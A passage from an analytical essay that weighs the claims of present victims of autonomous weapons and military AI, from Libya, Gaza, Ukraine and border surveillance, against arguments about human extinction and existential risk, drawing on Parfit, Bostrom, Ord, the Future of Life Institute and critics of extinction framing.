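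The United States had been a leading opponent of the ban. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers considered it lawful to blind people intentionally. After pressure from the organisation and 51 members of Congress, the Pentagon agreed on 1 September to support a ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently.

That phrase made the protocol narrow. It allows incidental blinding by lasers that armies use for other purposes, though it requires them to take precautions. Britain and the United States had worried that soldiers might face war crimes charges for accidents. The German delegation answered that the conference should worry about potential victims, not potential war criminals. Britain and the United States largely got their way, even though accidental blinding does the same harm to the victim.

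The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon largely because of victims they imagine. Those victims were easy to imagine because the lasers cause one characteristic injury, and autonomous weapons have no equivalent. Human Rights Watch conceded in its memorandum that blinding lasers are a single type of weapon, while autonomous weapons are a broad class. It also conceded that people found the lasers abhorrent because of the injury, whereas they object to autonomous weapons because a machine determines whom to kill. It argued that the larger scale of the danger only made a ban more urgent. But scale also makes a ban harder for armies to accept than the ban on blinding lasers, which let them keep the lasers they valued most.

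### Four possible victims

A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the broad definition of a victim in the Convention on Cluster Munitions and change only the name of the weapon. A victim would then be anyone who suffered one of the listed harms, from death or injury to the loss of income or rights, because of the use of an autonomous weapon. Establishing the cause is usually the main difficulty for autonomous weapons, but it is seldom hard for cluster munitions because the submunitions leave recognisable remains.

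The most famous possible victims of an AI weapon are fighters in Libya loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted them down as they retreated the year before. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives at a target and explodes. According to the panel, the systems could attack without a data link to an operator. Some news outlets concluded that a machine had killed a person autonomously for the first time.

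The panel itself didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and it published no evidence that the drones had chosen their own targets during the retreat. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. A fighter killed in the retreat would meet the definition's first condition, even if the attack on him was lawful. But no harm in Libya can be attributed to autonomy without both the identity of such a fighter and the weapon's records, and nobody has publicly provided either.

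People have certainly died in Gaza, but it is unclear what part software played in any one death. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the online outlet +972 on Lavender, the Israeli military's target-listing system. World Politics Review's *The Real 'Killer Robots' Are Already Here* (2024) summarises his report as saying that the lists included low-level suspected militants at home with their families, and that soldiers largely rubber-stamped the strikes. *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Hoppenbrouwers, 2024) quotes an Israeli intelligence officer on the system: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

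The Israeli military disputed Abraham's account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous officers, and the military has not published records that would let outsiders link a particular strike to a Lavender listing.

Consider a family killed by a bomb after Lavender listed the father and an officer approved the strike. They are plainly victims of the bombing, as are the relatives who mourn them, but not of an autonomous weapon, because a person authorised the attack. How much the software contributed depends on why the father was on the list:

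- If he was not a militant, the software made an error and the officer failed to catch it.
- If he was a militant, the family died because commanders chose to bomb him at home and accept the other deaths, which was a human policy.
- If he was so junior that no analyst would otherwise have spent time on him, the family died partly because software made it cheap to list men like him, even though it classified him correctly.

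The third possibility is easy to overlook because nothing malfunctions and a person remains legally responsible. It may matter most in a campaign with tens of thousands of listed targets. With this kind of speed and scale in mind, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for a halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Their demand would cover the family in Gaza. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*, they warned that human approval could itself become a way of rubber-stamping killings faster.

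Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones with automated final guidance. The operator marks a target on a video image, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. United Nations monitors have recorded hundreds of civilian deaths from short-range drones in the war, but it is usually uncertain whether a pilot or software was steering at impact.

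One of these drones might hit a woman on a bicycle. If the operator marked her as the target, he chose her, and the software did roughly what a missile's guidance system does. If he marked a military truck, and the software lost it behind smoke and locked on to her instead, the software selected her. Her injury can then be attributed to autonomy more directly than the deaths in Gaza can, even though the weapon had a human operator on paper. Investigators would need the video or flight data to tell the two cases apart, but the drone destroys itself on impact, and the army that launched it holds any recording.

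The last candidate is a traveller whom nobody attacks. A camera at a border crossing scans her face, software marks her as suspicious, and she goes home. IPS, a news agency, reports that AI is spreading from battlefields to border control and policing, and that facial recognition is strengthening surveillance. If being marked as suspicious kept the traveller from crossing the border to work, she would suffer economic loss and perhaps a serious impairment of her rights. The definition would still exclude her, because a camera is not a weapon.

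Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, argues that autonomous weapons that rely on AI could violate people's privacy before any attack, because developing and training them would probably require mass surveillance. The general claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish that this traveller's data went into a weapon. She may not even know about the mark, so she could hardly testify about it.

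Being sorted can also become dangerous later. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article on disability rights published on behalf of the ICRC, cites a *New York Post* story about a Taliban squad that used American biometric data to hunt Afghans. If the story is accurate, an armed group targeted people whom another army had only registered. The pursuers were human, however, so even this harm was not caused by an autonomous weapon.

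### Digital dehumanisation

Some campaigners would also count people whom this causal test excludes. Stop Killer Robots uses the term digital dehumanisation for reducing people to data that machines then use in decisions that harm them. Human Rights Watch gives the example of target profiles, which represent people by proxies such as weight, heat or sound. An autonomous weapon targets whoever matches the profile. These campaigners argue that such treatment is itself a wrong, separate from any injury that follows.

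On this view, an autonomous weapon would wrong a Libyan fighter even if it identified him correctly and attacked him lawfully. The father in Gaza would also have a complaint if the officer's approval was a formality. The traveller at the border arguably would too, provided that the mark against her harmed her. The view would add little to the complaint of a cyclist whom a drone operator had personally looked at and chosen.

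The argument from dignity also has a tactical advantage, because better sensors would not answer it. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if the objection is that machines can't tell civilians from fighters, the weapons become acceptable once people believe that machines can.

The disadvantage is that the harm becomes harder to see and the class of victims much larger. Nearly everyone now leaves data that a machine could use, so a campaign against digital dehumanisation starts to represent almost everyone, as extinction framing does. But Human Rights Watch expects the weapons to affect groups differently, including people of colour, women and men, and people with disabilities, whereas extinction would kill everyone.

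Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, rejects much of the moral case against autonomous weapons, including the claim that only humans can kill with dignity. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), a reply to Heller, quotes his main objections. Heller (2023) says that people determine what kinds of individuals and objects the weapon will target, and he thinks critics wrongly treat it as though it made decisions like a person. If that is right, whoever writes a target profile is the one who reduces others to data, using the weapon as a tool.

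Heller also doubts that impersonal killing is new. He cites "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place where an enemy may be hiding without knowing anything about who is there. Finally, he objects that a ban based on dignity would apply even if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths. He expects they would, because stress and bias lead human soldiers to break the laws of war. This last objection is particularly awkward for a campaign that puts victims first, because the civilians whom a more accurate weapon might spare matter as much as those it might kill, and neither group can speak at the talks in Geneva.

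Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply that the critics' case does not depend on soldiers being good. Unlike a machine, a soldier who fires at a treeline without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. As a real system, they cite Project Maven, an American targeting program that still requires human approval, and quote an account of people authorising up to 80 targets an hour in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'"

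Part of this disagreement is about facts. Heller's prediction depends on autonomous weapons killing fewer civilians in combat, and nobody has published enough evidence to show that they do. Schwarz and Renic have good reasons for doubt, such as poor training data, but some of their evidence comes from healthcare rather than war. The rest is a moral disagreement about whether the way an attacker reaches a decision can wrong someone who would have died anyway. Schwarz and Renic explain why a soldier's understanding matters to responsibility, but they are less clear about what difference it makes to the person in the treeline.

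Their example of Project Maven is also awkward for the campaign. If someone who clicks "Accept" 80 times an hour treats people as data, then the wrong comes from fast targeting by profile and does not require an autonomous weapon. That is a good reason to count the family in Gaza as victims of military AI, but it also casts doubt on whether a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would deal with digital dehumanisation.

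### People whom sensors misread

Disability-rights advocates make a more concrete complaint, because they can say which people a target profile is likely to misread. *The risks of autonomous weapons* argues that autonomous weapons would harm disabled people disproportionately because of bias in AI, armies and police forces. It adds that disabled people often struggle to obtain justice or humanitarian aid in wartime. Its evidence includes accounts from people who could not open a bank account because a machine could not take their fingerprints or other biometric data, including their voice.

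When a bank's scanner fails, a clerk can step in, but an AI weapon might act on its mistake before anyone could correct it. It might take a crutch for a rifle, or treat a deaf man as a threat because he did not stop when ordered. Human Rights Watch is concerned that such machines would miss cues in a person's voice or face, and that people confronted by a robot might not know how to behave. People whose speech or movements differ from those in the training data would presumably be at greater risk.

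None of this is a documented attack by an autonomous weapon on a disabled person. Stop Killer Robots helped fund the article, so it is not independent of the campaign. One of the article's references, a 2020 Associated Press story about an officer who killed an autistic Palestinian, complicates the argument because a human fired the shot. Heller could cite the case as easily as his opponents could.

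Harm caused by bias is also hard to attribute. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warned that AI can reproduce and amplify discrimination in ways that are difficult to detect. Suppose tests found that a system misidentified wheelchair users twice as often as other people. That would be strong evidence against the system, but it would not prove that bias had caused any particular death. A bereaved family might therefore have a good case as members of a group but be unable to prove their individual claim.

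The disability article is more convincing about who took part in the talks. It said in 2022 that disabled people, including survivors of armed conflict, had been left out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Survivors of cluster munitions had a role, though a limited one, in the process that banned those weapons. Some of them have injuries that biometric machines handle badly. Branislav Kapetanović, for example, lost both hands and has no fingerprints to scan.

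## What "humanity" means when extinction is the danger

Campaigners for victims and people who warn of extinction both claim to defend humanity. The word can mean the species, everyone now alive, or humaneness. If a writer switches between these meanings, a danger to "humanity" may seem to outweigh a danger to particular people, even though no one has argued that it does.

### The species, the living and the humane

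*Power of humanity* (2019), an ICRC blog post, distinguishes between humanity as "a species; a behaviour, and a global identity". The behaviour is humaneness. The global identity is close to the idea of everyone alive, though eight billion people can face the same danger without thinking of themselves as one group.

They can also face it unequally. A war between armies of autonomous weapons might eventually threaten everyone, but people living where those armies tried out their weapons would be in danger first. (Some critics add that talk of humanity has often left certain people out altogether.)

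The fate of the human species can differ from the fate of the people alive at the time. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that people could live for a thousand years if they gave up having children. If everyone chose this, nobody would die early, but human history would end with them. A catastrophe could also kill most people and leave enough survivors for the species to recover.

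Political theorists disagree about whether the species matters in its own right. Gallagher, in *Conceptualising humanity in the English School*, describes a "thin" view, on which humanity is worth exactly what its members are worth, and a "thick" view that values humankind as a whole. On the thin view, extinction is terrible because of what happens to each person, while on the thick view the loss of humankind as a whole matters too.

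Humaneness is a standard for conduct, so it doesn't depend on how many people are harmed. *Deciding what is humane*, a chapter on international law, describes humanity in this sense as a "yardstick". A guard who tortures one prisoner violates this standard without endangering the species.

### The Martens clause

Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually use "humanity" to mean humaneness, and they can cite a legal text, the Martens clause. Diplomats who drafted a treaty on the laws of war in 1899 knew they could not foresee every weapon, so they adopted the clause, named after a Russian delegate, as a standard for cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch's *Ban killer robots protect fundamental moral and legal principles* (2018) explains that, under the clause, states should reject any weapon that violates "the principles of humanity" or "the dictates of public conscience".

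Human Rights Watch applied both tests in its report *Heed the Call*. According to the organisation's announcement, *Killer robots fail key moral legal test* (2018), fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause. As the news site DIGIT summarised the reasoning, the principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity, and a machine lacks the emotion and the legal and ethical judgement that help people limit the harm they do. This argument concerns how a weapon treats the people it attacks, and it would apply even if only one person were ever attacked.

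The clause is too vague to settle the dispute. Heller, who denies that only humans can kill with dignity, would presumably deny that autonomous weapons breach the clause. Human Rights Watch itself concluded that states should adopt a ban, so it evidently did not expect them to treat the clause as a ban.

The campaign's titles and slogans are easy to misread now that extinction has become a common theme. *Losing Humanity*, for example, was about protecting civilians, not the end of the species. Campaigners do sometimes use "humanity" to mean everyone. *Stopping Killer Robots*, a Stop Killer Robots web page introducing a survey of governments' positions, refers to "a duty to protect humanity from this dangerous development". But the page calls human control over force an ethical imperative and a moral obligation, and it does not mention extinction.

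### Two definitions of existential risk

Academic work on existential risk is usually dated to *Existential risks*, a 2002 paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined such a risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and described it as a danger in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

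The gloss and the definition don't quite match. If machines replaced people and flourished, humankind would be gone, but intelligent life that began on Earth might have lost nothing. Someone who signed a statement about the extinction of humans would probably still object to that outcome.

Bostrom ranked catastrophes by how many people they affect and how badly. A conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime would be "extremely horrible" but "endurable", because humanity could recover. He added in brackets that such events might be "a local terminal risk" for persecuted ethnic groups. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that his definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and relegates mass suffering to a lesser category. It is legitimate to sort events by whether humanity could recover from them, as Bostrom did. The objection becomes serious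 when people use his categories to decide which dangers deserve attention, since a genocide then ranks below any event that might end the species.

The Australian philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in *The precipice* (2020). He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He counted three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore qualify even if it killed no one. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord denied that his focus on humanity implies that only humans count.

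Extinction is not always an existential catastrophe either. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the human species will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so the concern is early extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction gives the species more time, and the value of that time depends on what happens in it.

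### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for giving extinction special weight is about nuclear war. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, but he expected most people to think the opposite. Psychologists have since tested his guess about most people, as Warren (2019) reports in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*.

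Parfit would be wrong if only deaths counted, because a war that killed 99% of today's eight billion people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. His reason was that those last 80 million could have descendants. By his estimate, the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the whole of possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. Extinction would prevent everything that could have followed, which is far more than the large part of one century that a war with survivors may destroy.

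Jonathan Schell, an American writer who opposed nuclear weapons, made a similar point before Parfit. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that if the species destroyed itself, it would be "a death in the cradle". Concern for the long future was therefore part of the argument against nuclear weapons well before it was applied to AI.

Parfit gave two grounds for his view. Utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, and extinction would prevent all the happy lives that could have followed. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and moral progress, including progress towards "a wholly just world-wide community", and think the highest achievements are still to come. A campaigner for the rights of landmine survivors could accept this second ground without accepting the utilitarian one.

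The comparison also assumes that the survivors could rebuild and that the future would be worth having. If the survivors could not rebuild, the war that killed 99 percent would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and most of the difference would disappear. On the second assumption, Parfit's later essay acknowledged pessimists who are so saddened by the suffering in most lives that they would not regret the end of history. He answered that future people would be able to prevent most suffering. His answer depends on the hope that they would choose to do so, and advanced weapons are one reason to doubt it.

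### An example with invented figures

Parfit compared outcomes that he assumed would happen. Governments and campaigners have to choose between projects with uncertain outcomes, and a common method is to compare the expected number of lives each would save. This is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of saving them.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one project would cut the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 expected lives. Another project is a treaty that has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and would then spare 5,000 people a year for 20 years. It would save 100,000 people if it succeeded, or 30,000 expected lives. The extinction project saves almost 27 times as many expected lives, even though it has only one chance in ten thousand of making any difference.

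So far the example counts only people alive now, and leaves out the future generations Parfit had in mind. Suppose that a trillion more people will live if the species survives, which is again an invented number. The table shows what happens to the extinction project as the assumed cut in risk gets smaller.

| Invented cut in extinction risk | Expected lives, people alive now | Expected lives, with a trillion future people |
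|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | About 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | About 10,000 |

The treaty's 30,000 is higher than the extinction project's figure in three of the six cells. If only living people count, the treaty's figure is higher whenever the project cuts the risk of extinction by less than about one in 267,000. Counting future generations as well lowers that threshold to roughly one in 34 million.

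### Objections to the calculation

Nobody can check the figures that decide the result. Researchers can count casualties before and after a treaty, as they do for cluster munitions, although they can't be sure the treaty caused the change. But if a project cuts the risk of extinction from, say, 5 percent to 4.99 percent, nobody can observe the difference. A supporter of the project can therefore choose a figure from the top row of the table, and a sceptic one from the bottom, without being proved wrong.

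Defenders reply that a risk doesn't have to be likely to be worth reducing. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) attributes to Bostrom the point that when the loss is enormous, even a small reduction in its probability has a very high expected value. Defenders could add that anyone who ignores the risk is in effect setting its probability at zero, which is also a guess. Both replies justify some concern about extinction, but a foundation can't use them to determine whether the probability is one in ten thousand or one in a hundred million.

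Some economists would avoid huge numbers by discounting future deaths at a fixed annual rate. Parfit objected that at 5 percent a year, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 400 years. (Compounding actually gives about 300 million, which is hardly more acceptable.) He thought a death matters as much whenever it happens, but he accepted discounting a prediction because it is likely to be wrong. A defender of the extinction project who follows Parfit therefore can't dismiss doubts about the one-in-ten-thousand figure.

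Another objection is that the calculation ignores who bears the harm. The treaty scores 30,000 whether the people it spares live all over the world or belong to one minority that an army has been hunting. A project could even raise its score by moving a danger from a crowded country to a thinly populated one. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which the United States resumes nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. He denied that it could justifiably give less weight to the deaths of foreigners and move the tests to the Indian Ocean. Writing about how benefits are shared between generations, he also argued that people who care about fairness should add a principle of fair distribution to the principle of doing the most good. This is a good answer to the objection, but anyone who accepts it can no longer settle the matter by comparing 800,000 with 30,000.

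The last objection is that people who will never exist because the species died out can't complain to diplomats, as cluster munition survivors can, about what a weapon did to them. It also isn't obvious that anyone has wronged these people.

Parfit ​discussed a related puzzle, in which a large social policy, such as expanding nuclear power, changes when people meet and have children, and therefore who is born. If radioactive waste kills people centuries later, those people would not have existed under a safer policy. Provided that their lives were worth living, the risky policy was "worse for no one". Parfit was sure that something was wrong with such a policy, but he admitted that he had failed to find the principle that explained it. He wrote that his conclusion should if possible be kept from the officials who decide on nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to decide well if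 they falsely believed that the policy would harm identifiable future people. His remark suggests that people find it much easier to act for a victim.

Defenders can partly reply that extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, who would have as strong a complaint as anyone. In the invented example, the 800,000 expected lives are all those of people who can already speak. The people a treaty would spare are also mostly unidentified, but survivors of earlier attacks speak for them. Extinction has no earlier attack of the same kind, and so no such survivors. The objection about missing claimants is therefore strongest against the trillion future people, whose number also accounts for most of the total in the right-hand column.

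### The Future of Life Institute's case

Autonomous weapons do not look like a threat to the species. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer one way to connect them to existential risk, using Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which is not itself an existential risk but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. Their standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons. They think an AI arms race could create pressure to invest in autonomous weapons and make a physical conflict more likely.

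The Future of Life Institute had made a fuller case two years earlier. Anthony Aguirre (2020), a physicist and one of its founders, wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find out where money and effort do the most good. He had the impression that some of them thought autonomous weapons unimportant, and he argued that the weapons belonged on their list of concerns.

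Aguirre argued, in part, that governments could use a treaty on autonomous weapons to start learning how to cooperate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, might set off a dangerous race between states, and rivals would have to cooperate to control it. Autonomous weapons were unpopular and had few companies lobbying for them, and Aguirre called a treaty on them "the easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to reach an agreement.

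He also argued that small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill thousands without an army. He supposed that each would cost $100, that half would fail and that delivery would double the price. On those assumptions, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, or $400 per death, and the drones might fit in one shipping container. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they could pick out people by ethnicity, language or clothing. The obvious victims would be a targeted minority, so on this point the arguments from catastrophe and from victims largely overlap.

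Aguirre was most worried about escalation. An army wants its weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable machine, so each side has a reason to make its weapons faster and harder to predict. When these weapons meet, they may react to each other too quickly for anyone to step in, and a skirmish could grow into a nuclear war. He estimated that a large nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people, and cited estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the likelihood of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that likelihood by a tenth, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million. He did not expect the weapons to save nearly that many soldiers.

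Aguirre called it "a deep moral error" to let machines decide to take a human life, but he said that such concerns were not foremost when measured by expected utility. He also set aside software that helps people identify targets, because a human still makes the decision. His argument therefore doesn't cover the family in Gaza whose father was on a list made by Lavender.

### What critics on the forum answered

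The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kyle Bogosian had already argued that the movement should not spend effort on stopping autonomous weapons. *On AI weapons*, a longer review on the same forum, had concluded that such weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though with considerable uncertainty.

A forum member who had written sceptical posts answered Aguirre point by point. The critic questioned the idea of a treaty as practice, asking whether the Mine Ban Treaty had taught anyone much about controlling AGI. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was the better comparison. Docherty classifies that convention as a security treaty, so Aguirre was looking to a different tradition from the one survivors had shaped. The critic also predicted that an agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Six years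 later, the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding measures, and that prediction looks better than Aguirre's hope for an easy success.

The critic was less convincing about drones. The critic wrote that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles, and that defences would improve as well. These are reasonable doubts about a massacre launched from one container, but the critic also took the lack of any public program to build such drones as a sign that they were "not so easy or useful". Short-range drones have since killed hundreds of civilians in Ukraine, although nobody has documented an autonomous attack on anything like the scale Aguirre described.

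The two then argued over his calculation. The critic started from 87,000 deaths a year in wars involving states. If automation cut these by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. The critic accepted that a 10% increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought that figure too pessimistic, because wars with fewer human losses at the start should be less likely to escalate. By the end, the critic agreed that the danger of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the weapons' direct effects.

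Their figures support less than either of them claimed. At the bottom of Aguirre's range, raising the risk of nuclear war by a tenth adds 500,000 expected deaths, fewer than the 650,000 lives the critic hoped to save. With the critic's middle values of four billion deaths and a 10 percent chance of war, it adds 40 million. Whether autonomous weapons save lives on balance depends on these widely differing estimates of nuclear war, and on whether the weapons would reduce war deaths by a quarter, as the critic simply assumed.

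Another commenter questioned whether stability is always good. Autonomous weapons might let an autocrat stay in power without popular support, since they would fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse. If such regimes spread and lasted, they could amount to the permanent dystopia in Ord's definition. *On AI weapons* likewise urged people to worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. In such cases, the danger to humanity's future would begin with a government suppressing its own people.

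## The charge that extinction talk erases people already targeted

Critics who bring this charge of erasure against extinction framing emphasise different parts of it, but the whole argument has four steps:

1. Some populations already suffer AI-assisted force.
2. Extinction framing places the danger in the future and on everyone alike.
3. Whatever people present as a danger of extinction gains attention, money and authority.
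4. People already harmed therefore lose attention, money and authority.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. The argument also needs the premise that both causes draw on the same limited supply, because otherwise one could gain without the other losing.

Critics also mean different things by erasure. Some mean that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harm. Others think the "we" in warnings of extinction leaves many people out. Indigenous writers and their allies add that for colonised peoples the end of a world has already happened. Still others argue that naming "AI" as the threat hides the states and firms that use it. Only the first complaint depends on extinction and present harm competing for attention, so the others could be true even if victims lost none.

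### Who makes the charge

Singh and Vale make this charge most fully in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay they wrote as doctoral researchers for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They argue that AI already exposes people in the Global South to dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the literature on existential risk, and that visions of a distant AI apocalypse distract from these dangers.

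Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, also attack extinction talk directly, but they target popular writing about the end of the world in general. They ask whose world these writers expect to end, and conclude that the writers care mainly about "securing white futures".

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to eugenics, and argue that its developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies behind AGI, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Their main target is the effort to build AGI, but their argument also bears on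 extinction framing because much of the concern about extinction comes from the same circles.

Two other works supply a premise for this charge without attacking extinction framing. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) criticize policymakers for fixating on the chance that AI will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while neglecting its present use in surveillance and targeting. They do not discuss human extinction. They use "existential" to describe limitations that might rule out military use of commercial AI models altogether.

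On an ICRC blog, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues that autonomous weapons will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist them. He doesn't accuse people who warn of extinction of hiding this.

### Harm that is already happening

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is enough to support the first step, even though nobody outside the military can say how much the software contributed to a particular death. Some critics make stronger claims. Singh and Vale write that Israel and the United States have used lethal autonomous weapons across the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa, but their evidence of civilian casualties includes a 2012 report on strikes by drones flown by human crews, who decided when to fire. Owuamanam says the attack reported in Libya in 2020 crossed the threshold to autonomous killing, but the published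 evidence does not establish that it did.

Another common claim is that rich countries test these systems on poor ones. Marriage, in *AI warfare and power*, writes that people and companies in rich nations own the technology while armies deploy and test it in the Global South, and she names Iran, Palestine, Pakistan and Yemen. Acheson (2025), writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly says that countries of the South are not developing or using AI weapons but are "already becoming the battlegrounds" for them.

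Acheson's own survey of the arms industry complicates a neat division between attackers in the North and victims in the South. It includes a plan by the American company Anduril and India's Mahindra Group to build drones together, as well as AI-powered drones in Ukraine, a testing ground in Europe. Owuamanam reports that more than forty countries now have armed drones, up from fewer than ten in 2010, and that over 65 armed groups have some drone capability. Many future attackers will presumably come from the same regions as their victims. Acheson partly allows for this by adding that the rich will use AI against the poor of their own countries, through policing and border control. However, the charge of erasure depends only on AI-assisted force already harming some people, wherever they and their attackers live.

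### Does extinction divert attention?

Singh and Vale use the researcher Karin Kuhlemann's explanation of why some dangers attract more interest than others. The risks she calls "sexy" are easy to picture, fall clearly within an academic field, strike suddenly and involve technology. A superintelligent machine that turns on its makers fits this description fairly well, while the growing heaps of electronic waste that Singh and Vale worry about do not. But an AI-assisted air strike is also sudden, technological and easy to picture, so the theory explains the neglect of waste better than the neglect of bombing.

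Singh and Vale argue that researchers in the North largely set the agenda and so influence which problems get studied with limited funds, but they give no figures. The largest sums the critics mention are for building AI and weapons rather than warning about either. Owuamanam reports that investors put more than $146 billion into autonomous weapons start-ups in the first five months of 2026, and DAIR mocks the $7 trillion it says Sam Altman wanted for AGI. A group that helps bombing survivors may well compete with extinction researchers for a foundation's grant, but the billions going into AI and weapons have other causes.

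The evidence on authority is better. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the warning, became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI.

So at least one prominent person who warns of extinction gained an official role, although Bengio was already among the best-known scientists in the field. It is harder to show that victims of military AI lost a role as a result. The EU's AI Act, which the code supplements, does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a survivor of an air strike would have had little influence through that working group whoever chaired it. Critics could answer that the exemption is itself a kind of erasure, but European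 governments had their own reason for wanting it, to keep control of national defence.

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of "speculative" existential risks to take over decisions about how much danger the public should accept. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether society will tolerate it. Khlaaf and West say armies are adopting AI faster and under weaker safety standards because AI developers now both measure the risk and decide whether it is tolerable.

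Khlaaf and West mention two fears that usually support opposite policies. Fear of losing a race with China is a reason to give armies AI sooner, while fear of extinction is normally a reason to slow down. Their account fits a company that warns of catastrophe and then sells its models to an army. It fits Anthony Aguirre much less well, because he cited catastrophic risk as a reason for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

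People who warn of extinction can also reply that it is consistent to care about both extinction and present harms. The Future of Life Institute works on both, and Dan Hendrycks mentioned present harms when he presented the 2023 statement. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one concern excludes the other. It is less helpful when governments write rules, because a rule must specify the conditions under which it applies, and conditions written for one danger can miss the other.

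*Mind the Gap* contains the best example. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no existing model exceeded these thresholds, which Khlaaf and colleagues say came from the fear that powerful models would help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

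An army could buy a smaller commercial model and use it to read intercepted messages and draft a list of people to attack. The model might be useless for making a nerve agent, and its developer would have had nothing to report under the order, but the people on the list would still be in danger. Such a use is plausible, since Khlaaf and colleagues mention a defence contractor, Primer, that advertised software for generating targeting reports from public sources. They would start with the data instead, and want governments to consider removing personal information from commercial models' training data and keeping military systems separate from those models.

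The example shows how a rule written for one danger can overlook people endangered by another. But it concerns weapons of mass destruction, most of which could not come close to causing human extinction. An administration that wanted AI for its own armed forces might also have left targeting unrestricted even if nobody had worried about engineered plagues. None of the critics measured whether public concern about extinction reduces concern for victims.

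### Who "we" are

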